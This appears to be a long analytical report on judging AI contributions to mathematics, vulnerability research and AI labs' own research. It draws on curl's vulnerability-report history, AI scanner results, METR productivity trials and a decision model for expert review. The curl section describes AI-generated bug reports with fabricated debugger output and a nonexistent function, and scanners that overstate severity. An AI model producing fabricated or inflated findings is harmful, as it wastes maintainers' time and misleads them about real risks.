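A video is itself a proxy for understanding, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for. *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* (Bumiller) reports that Tao and others want stronger oral defences in mathematical training. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them.

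### No failure rate

People write case reports about successes. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones, and its announcement describes two solutions, for Navier–Stokes and for the unforced Euler equations. The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. These figures give some idea of how much output the other attempts took, but the announcement doesn't list all of those attempts or explain how they failed. The people reporting these cases also had reasons to publicise them, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI models and Axiom's business is formal verification.

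Selecting from many attempts affects formal proofs differently from proofs that a model grader has passed. The kernel accepts almost no invalid proofs, so a checked proof is as likely to be correct after 10,000 attempts as after one. But repeated attempts still make misstated problems more common among the results, because the kernel accepts proofs of those too.

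## Field records: AI in vulnerability research

A computer can confirm that a program crashes, but people have to decide whether the crash is a vulnerability, because no program can check that the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Some maintainers and companies publish what became of the suspected flaws they handled, so readers can compare the number of reports with the number that mattered.

### From suspected flaw to shipped fix

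The fullest record comes from curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It is installed perhaps 30 billion times, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, explains how it handles vulnerability reports in blog posts collected under *Category Archives*.

| Stage | What people do | What they can count |
| --- | --- | --- |
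| Report | A researcher describes a suspected flaw, ideally with a reproducer (a small program that triggers it) | Reports |
| Assessment | Maintainers decide whether the behaviour is a fault and whether an attacker could use it | Vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and false reports |
| Rating | They grade each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical | Vulnerabilities of each grade |
| Repair | They write and test a fix | Fixes |
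| Publication | They release a new version, with an advisory and a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability | CVEs |
| Installation | Users, and companies that build curl into their products, update their copies | Very little |

Installation is hard to count because curl's maintainers don't control most copies. Stenberg describes a large American power company that found an outdated copy on its Windows computers and asked the project to upgrade it. He couldn't help because an unknown application had installed the copy, and only that application's makers could safely replace it.

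A CVE count is easy to get, but it depends on which bugs the maintainers class as vulnerabilities. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checks a website's certificate. The team gave it no CVE because an attack would have needed a web address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing that no CVE was needed. The dispute lasted six months beyond the fix, presumably because a CVE is valuable to the person credited with it. Stenberg points out that each CVE also takes up time at the many organisations that have to decide whether to update.

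### What earns a point in a security benchmark

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark CyberGym from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. An AI system gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. It earns the point if it produces an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Testing both versions helps rule out unrelated crashes, which would normally happen in both.

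A failed attempt at a CyberGym task scores zero, the same as no attempt, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. Every task also contains a flaw and comes with a description of it, so the system never has to decide whether there is anything to find. Someone who scans curl has no description to work from and doesn't know whether a flaw exists. Solving a CyberGym task is therefore good evidence that a system can demonstrate a flaw, but weak evidence that its unprompted reports will be worth reading.

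The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, came closer to a real search for flaws. In the 2025 final, teams' systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had inserted into real projects, including curl. Teams lost points for inaccurate submissions. According to Stenberg, they also lost points if a rival team managed to break one of their repairs. Real fixes now get similar scrutiny, as researchers feed each new curl fix to their models to look for anything it missed.

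Stenberg examined the flaws inserted into curl and found them rather straightforward. Three of the six were nearly the same crude mistake, placed in code for made-up protocols. He suspected that the teams had more trouble with the number of other potential issues their tools would have reported. One curl task listed no vulnerabilities, and he couldn't tell whether it was a trick question. Tasks without a flaw would be useful in any benchmark because they show how often a system raises a false alarm.

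Inserted flaws have one advantage over field records: the organisers know how many there are and can count the ones a system misses. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so its maintainers can measure what share of reports are real, but not what share of curl's flaws have been reported.

### curl's record up to the end of its bounty

For more than six years, curl paid for vulnerability reports, from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg recalled that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026, the share was more like one in 20 or 30.

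Many of the bad reports were made up by AI. One from May 2025 included fake output from a debugging session and attributed the bug to a function that didn't exist in curl. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, its bounty platform, and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025. In January, seven more arrived within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 16 January 2026 that some of the seven were real bugs but none was a vulnerability, and that the project had received 20 reports so far that year. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) gives the impression that none of the 20 reports identified a vulnerability, but Stenberg made that claim only about the seven. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January.

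Over the same period, other people were using AI to find real faults in curl. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an interview in which Stenberg says that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports led to corrections. Many of these probably came from users of two AI tools, ZeroPath and AISLE, who had sent him long lists of potential issues. In his weekly email of 17 October 2025, Stenberg wrote that the lists contained 809 entries in total. The team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, while nearly 700 led to no improvement.

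### Better reports, and far more of them

Stenberg (2026) wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that worthless reports had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, about the same as in 2024, and more of the other reports described real bugs.

The workload did not return to its old level, because the team received many more reports. By late May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). If 100 reports in 2024 contained 16 vulnerabilities, 450 reports with the same precision would contain 72. The team would also have to assess and reject 378 reports, up from 84. The share of good reports can therefore hold steady or even rise while the burden grows.

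The strain was severe enough that curl refused all vulnerability reports in July, except those from customers with support contracts. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, work that the reports had crowded out. Counts of flaws found and fixed don't include this lost work. On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that outsiders would help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, so the team accepted the risk only for less serious flaws.

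Stenberg notes in a post about rewriting curl in another language that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. As of May, it had published only 188 in its entire history. Most of the flaws were minor, but many people benefit from the fixes.

### What four scans found

Several security companies and AI developers have scanned curl themselves, which makes it possible to compare their claims with the maintainers' verdicts.

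| Scan in 2026 | Findings reported | Vulnerabilities that curl confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer from Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1, by the following week |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April as a model unusually good at finding flaws. The model's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers agreed with one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, which defines how the software should behave. Behaviour that looks wrong without that documentation may be intended. Aletheia had similar trouble with the Erdős problems, where it lacked the website's definitions.

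The Mythos report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with almost no false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but that AI tools in general are much better than traditional code analysers. He acknowledges that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes in curl, so the easier faults were gone by the time Mythos searched the code.

The June findings came from an engineer at Trail of Bits, a security company, working in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI. In his weekly email of 12 June 2026, Stenberg presumed that the engineer used OpenAI's models. The 22 issues varied in severity, so not all of them were claims of a vulnerability.

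On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, which led to six CVEs within days, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort's company sells the tool, but Stenberg himself posted the count of 29. Evidently, a good scanner can find nothing in code that still has flaws.

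Anthropic's OSS Scanner scans open-source projects that sign up. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the patch proposed for the last one would have created the vulnerability it described.

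The curl team confirmed 11% of the scanner's reports as vulnerabilities, which was below curl's average for the year, and classed 80% as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of other reports. Part of the difference arose because the team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities much too often. He also found the problems rather theoretical, because users had never run into them.

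Yet the same scanner had already produced one of the most important reports curl has received in years. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report a high-severity flaw, a grade that curl had given only twice since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg considers a successful attack very unlikely, because many conditions would have to hold at once. But if the flaw was worth an early release, finding it was worth more than finding the five low-severity ones together. A confirmed share counts every vulnerability equally, so judging OSS Scanner only by its 11% would miss most of its value to curl.

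### Reward, tool and user

Curl's reports improved soon after it stopped paying for them, which suggests that the money had attracted the bad ones, but the timing makes this hard to establish. Four days after the bounty ended, Stenberg saw little difference. By the end of February the flood of reports had largely stopped, but the project had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub. It moved back on 1 March and soon received a record number of reports, so people were clearly willing to report flaws without being paid.

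Better tools probably explain most of the improvement, as Stenberg argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. HackerOne had changed almost nothing, and maintainers of many other projects, including some that don't use HackerOne, saw the same improvement, so a change at curl alone can't explain it.

Rewards may still matter where people can earn them with little effort. ITPro reports that Google has paused its open-source bounty, which had still been paying rewards, because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid.

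The user's contribution is easiest to see in late 2025, when curl received good and bad AI-assisted reports at the same time. In the December week when all twelve HackerOne reports failed, Stenberg was also receiving a stream of good ones, some by email. The people who sent the good reports may have had better tools as well as more skill, so the comparison can't separate the two. But checking that a function exists before reporting a fault in it doesn't take an advanced model. Stenberg told his audience that the problem was people who pass on an AI's claim without verifying it.

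As tools improve, careful reporters find the same flaws, which creates a different problem. The maintainer of HAProxy, another widely used program, has received reports of the same vulnerability several days in a row. A duplicate report may be correct and well written, but like a rediscovered solution to an Erdős problem, it gives the recipient no new information.

### Project Glasswing and Big Sleep

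Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. It started in April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access to Mythos. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It added that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

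Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May this had produced 23,019 suspected issues, 6,202 of them rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* gives the later stages. Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real. They confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4%, so more than a third of the findings presented as severe were less serious or not real. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. (The Hacker News (2026) gives 1,726 as the number of real findings, more than 90.6% of 1,752, so it was probably counting a wider group.)

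In November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, analysed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The counts below are dated 2 November, cover all severities, and come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Stage | Findings |
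| --- | --- |
| All candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed, but withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed and not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported and not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only 0.6% of the candidates, or 3% of the listed findings, were marked as fixed. The backlog had also grown since September, with Anthropic adding nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes.

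The number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of listed fixes, and projects such as curl publish a CVE only when they release the fixed version. Some of those CVEs may, however, come from work outside the ledger.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. This is weak evidence against the programme, which aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that they were fixed in time.

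Anthropic's partners had more success fixing their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than the ledger lists for all open-source projects combined. Mozilla knows its code and can assign staff to the work, whereas some volunteer maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

The ledger omits 30,617 of the candidates, so outsiders know little more about them than their number. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold details, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking the programme's claims. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises the expectation that readers take the data on trust, and calls it odd that so few of the flaws had patches.

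In August 2025, Google announced the first batch of 20 flaws found by its comparable system, Big Sleep. Google said that the AI had found and reproduced each flaw, and that an expert had reviewed each report before the company sent it. Because the 20 include only findings that passed review, calculating Big Sleep's precision would also require the number that the experts rejected.

### A real bug or a vulnerability

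Anthropic's rate of real findings, over 90%, and curl's 11% largely measure different things. Anthropic explains on its dashboard that the outside firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug and then assess its severity. Curl's 11% is the share of reports that were vulnerabilities, five of the 45 it received in November. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so by Anthropic's standard 91% of the reports were correct, almost exactly Anthropic's figure from May.

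The agreement is partly luck, because the May figure covers only findings rated high or critical, and nearly all of curl's were rated low. But the result depends heavily on how success is defined. A developer who wants to improve the code would count 41 useful reports, while a security team deciding which software to update right away would count five at most.

By November Anthropic's claimed rate had risen to 94.2%, and VulnCheck asks how this accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings. If only withdrawn findings count as failures, 94.3% of the ledger's entries are good, but this falls to 72% if duplicates count too. The higher figure is the right one for judging the model's accuracy, and the lower one for judging how much new information the maintainers got.

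### What triage costs

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that each report takes the team hours to days. Better reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

At four hours per report, assessing one report a day would take 28 hours a week. One in nine reports in the November batch was a confirmed vulnerability. At that rate, finding each low-severity vulnerability would take 36 hours of assessment, though the team would also learn about seven ordinary bugs.

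Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company might not review every finding, and Contrast has a reason to stress the problem because it sells security products. But half an hour is short compared with the time reviews have taken at curl.

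Anthropic has met the same limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. OSS Scanner also leaves assessment to the projects that sign up. Maintainers get findings sooner this way, but they then have to do the assessment that the firms Anthropic hired would otherwise do.

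### Cryptographic results that are cheap to check

Two AI results in cryptography from 2026 needed far less work from the people who received them. The clearer case concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting internet traffic. The curves in a widely used American standard come from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness.

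Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to trace the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Human searchers had followed an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he reproduced the result.

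A reader can check such a claim by starting the generator at the stated time and comparing its output with the published seeds. A match could hardly be a coincidence. Each seed has 160 bits, and the 1990s had about 315 million seconds. If the clock counted seconds, the chance that any of those starting times would produce a given seed by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁹. The reader doesn't need to know how the model found the answer or how many wrong answers it tried first.

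The check proves where the seeds came from, but not that the agency was honest. Someone could have tried many starting times and kept a seed that gave a weak curve. But they had only a few hundred million times to choose from, so they would have needed great luck to find a weakness that occurs in, say, one curve in a trillion. The discovery therefore makes a hidden weakness much less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

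The other result was an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack's publication. They may have seen the attack earlier and so had more than a day to check it.

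An attack like this is harder to check than a seed, because specialists have to follow an argument about how many steps it needs. But HAWK's designers had stated how strong it was meant to be, so showing that an attacker needed far less work refuted their claim, and nobody had to debate whether the result mattered. No product used HAWK yet, so there was nothing to repair or update.

Curl has no such fixed threshold. Its maintainers can't see how people use its 30 billion installations, so they have to estimate whether any real application would ever meet the conditions in a report. A reproducer shows only whether the program misbehaves. Anthropic supplied one with each of the 45 findings in November, and the team still had to argue about what most of them meant. The team confirmed the high-severity flaw in September quickly because its reproducer also showed the damage an attacker could do.

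The number of results also matters. Anthropic's staff selected the results it presented, one answer about the seeds and one attack on HAWK, whereas curl's maintainers received 45 reports in one email and had to do the selecting themselves. Stenberg asks reporters to do some of this work by opening each report with a few human-written sentences on the problem and the harm it causes. A reporter who can't write them, he argues, doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

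## Surveys and productivity data from researchers

It is easy to ask people whether an AI system helped them, but their answers are another proxy measure and can mislead. People may misjudge how much time they saved, or they may save time on work of little value. METR has tested the accuracy of such judgements about time by comparing software developers' impressions with their measured working times.

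### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers working on mature open-source projects, in which they had an average of five years' experience. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent. After each task with AI, they also estimated how much time it saved.

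According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been very small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

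The trial is weak evidence about how fast people work with current systems, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It remains better evidence about self-reports, because experienced developers were judging familiar work they had just finished, and on average they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

### Why the follow-up is harder to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

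METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

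Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 65 with it, so the trial would show a saving of only 7%.

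Time measurements had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, and comparing times doesn't capture that difference.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. METR could go back to fixed tasks that it chooses itself, so that participants can't withhold any. This would make the comparison cleaner, but the tasks would be less like the developers' normal work.

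Someone's refusal to work without AI is not good evidence that it saves them a lot of time, either. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But the 2025 trial found that work can feel much easier without being much faster.

### Saving time on work that matters less

Even an accurate estimate of the time AI saves can overstate the value of its help. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary research, which AI doesn't speed up. In the other four hours, she uses AI to build a data display that would have taken 44 hours by hand. She has doubled her speed, doing 80 hours' worth of work in 40. But if the display is worth no more to the project than four hours of ordinary research, her week was no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

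Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026).

The value figures may be too high as well. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have judged their gains more accurately, or the trial may have made them too sceptical.

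The sample was also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already increased the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the survey.

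### Twelve times and 1.9 times at Anthropic

The largest difference between felt and measured progress comes from Anthropic. METR staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much AI was accelerating its research. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at only 1.9 times their earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's 95% confidence interval for this figure as 1.5 to 2.8 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

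The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had not released.

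These figures measure different things. The employees compared their work with what they could do without AI. The index compares recent progress with progress before October 2025, when AI was already helping to some extent. The poll is also about how fast employees work, which is only one factor in the model progress that the index tracks.

Suppose everyone at the company did work 12 times as fast, but half the time needed to improve a model had gone to training runs and experiments that nobody could speed up. The improvement would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. If each improvement were also harder to find than the last, progress would be slower still.

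The two figures can therefore both be true, but that is no reason to believe the figure of 12. Critics had already objected to Anthropic's earlier polls. In May, METR (2026) criticised one survey for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question another figure was based on and how long people had spent answering it.

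Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. The argument depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful because the maintainers in METR's patch reviews often complained of verbose code.

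The benchmark figure is also a proxy. Infobae notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR and Naam also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of spending.

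Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic cut material from the report of about 100 pages, including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say that they depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, his reasons were that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it access to their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, according to Infobae, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret.

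### How OpenAI counts a successful task

OpenAI examines the outcomes of tasks its researchers gave to agents, which avoids relying on memory. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rates for particular kinds of work come from OpenAI, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

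| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

In September OpenAI said that its earlier figures used an "agentic classifier" to judge success, a kind of model grader that searches each session for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology for the November report, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

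Leaving out uncertain outcomes is reasonable, but it probably excludes a larger share of the work that is hard to judge. It is usually easy to tell whether a training run started, but it may take months to learn whether an analysis led a team to the right conclusion, and an agent reading the session may find no evidence either way. The success rates therefore describe the part of research that is easier to check, as METR's time horizons do.

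Changes in what people delegate can also change the overall success rate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code that serves models, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grew from 30% of the tasks to 60%, overall success would rise from 41% to 57%, although the agents had not improved. By contrast, OpenAI's September report says that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the rate.

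TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, one researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said his idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are subjective,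 but they describe where ideas come from, which a task success rate does not measure.

### Google DeepMind's code changes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures behind this finding. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that people delegated entirely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

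The 75% and 88% figures are compatible, because an agent can write every line of a change while a person tells it what to fix. The 88% figure also doesn't mean that people did most of the work, since a change that needed one small correction may count the same as one that needed constant direction. A company would make its research sound far more automated by publishing only the 75% figure than by publishing only the 88% figure.

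DeepMind's internal capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. The increase of about 30% in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, but a real acceleration of that size could be present without showing up clearly in the data. The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, whose impressions could be wrong in either direction. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more enthusiastic that week, saying that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

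### Heavy use and the value of the results

Usage data are good evidence that researchers have adopted AI. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Staff also seem to value it highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff.

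These were hypothetical trades, and the researchers don't pay for their own AI use, so changes in their behavior are more convincing. OpenAI's September report describes falling attendance at the office hours where teams helped researchers with technical problems, and one team has ended its sessions. Fewer people were also asking for help in one of the main support channels. Agents have evidently taken over some of this work, which fits their 72% success rate on technical questions.

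But none of this measures how valuable the research was. A researcher can run ten times as many experiments and learn little from them, or get one important result from a single conversation with an agent. OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

Nearly all these figures describe people who write software or build AI systems. METR's survey included academics, but it has no separate results for mathematicians or security researchers. Applying the general figures to them would be risky, partly because the person who saves time is often not the person who has to check the result. Suppose someone uses AI to write a vulnerability report in ten minutes instead of five hours, and the maintainers then spend four hours establishing that the flaw isn't real. The reporter can truthfully say that AI made the work 30 times faster, but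 that figure leaves out the maintainers' time. People who submit AI-written proofs can shift work onto referees in the same way. A survey of these fields would have to ask the people who receive AI output as well as those who produce it.

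## Deciding when AI may work without expert review

Expert review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. That depends on how often the output is good, how much damage a bad output would do, and how many bad outputs the expert would catch.

### A small decision model

Let p be the chance that an output is good, B the benefit of using a good one, and L the loss from relying on a bad one. A check costs C and misses a share m of the bad outputs. For simplicity, suppose it never rejects a good one.

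Someone who uses every output unchecked gains, on average,

pB − (1 − p)L.

With a check, bad outputs do harm only when the check misses them, so the average gain is

pB − (1 − p)mL − C.

Skipping the check therefore pays only when

(1 − p)(1 − m)L < C.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. B drops out because the user gets the benefit with or without the check. B still matters for deciding whether to use the system at all, since the alternative, discarding every output, yields zero.

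The table gives the loss above which a check pays for itself, as a multiple of its cost.

| Share of outputs that are good | Perfect check | Check that misses 20% | Check that misses 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,000 |

If the check also rejects a share f of the good outputs, its total cost is C + pfB. A check that rejects many good outputs can therefore be worse than no check when most outputs are good and valuable.

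### Two worked cases

In DeepMind's trial on the Erdős problems, 6.5% of the answers that passed the model grader were correct and addressed the intended question. Using such answers without review would be worthwhile only if the value of a good one were more than 14 times the damage done by a bad one. If reviewers check every answer and make no mistakes, the average gain per answer is 0.065B − C, where B is the value of a good answer and C is the effort of reviewing one. Review is therefore worthwhile only if B is more than about 15C. If a review takes a specialist ten hours, a good answer has to be worth more than 150 hours of the specialist's time. A solution to a famous conjecture would easily be worth that much, but few solutions to minor Erdős problems would be.

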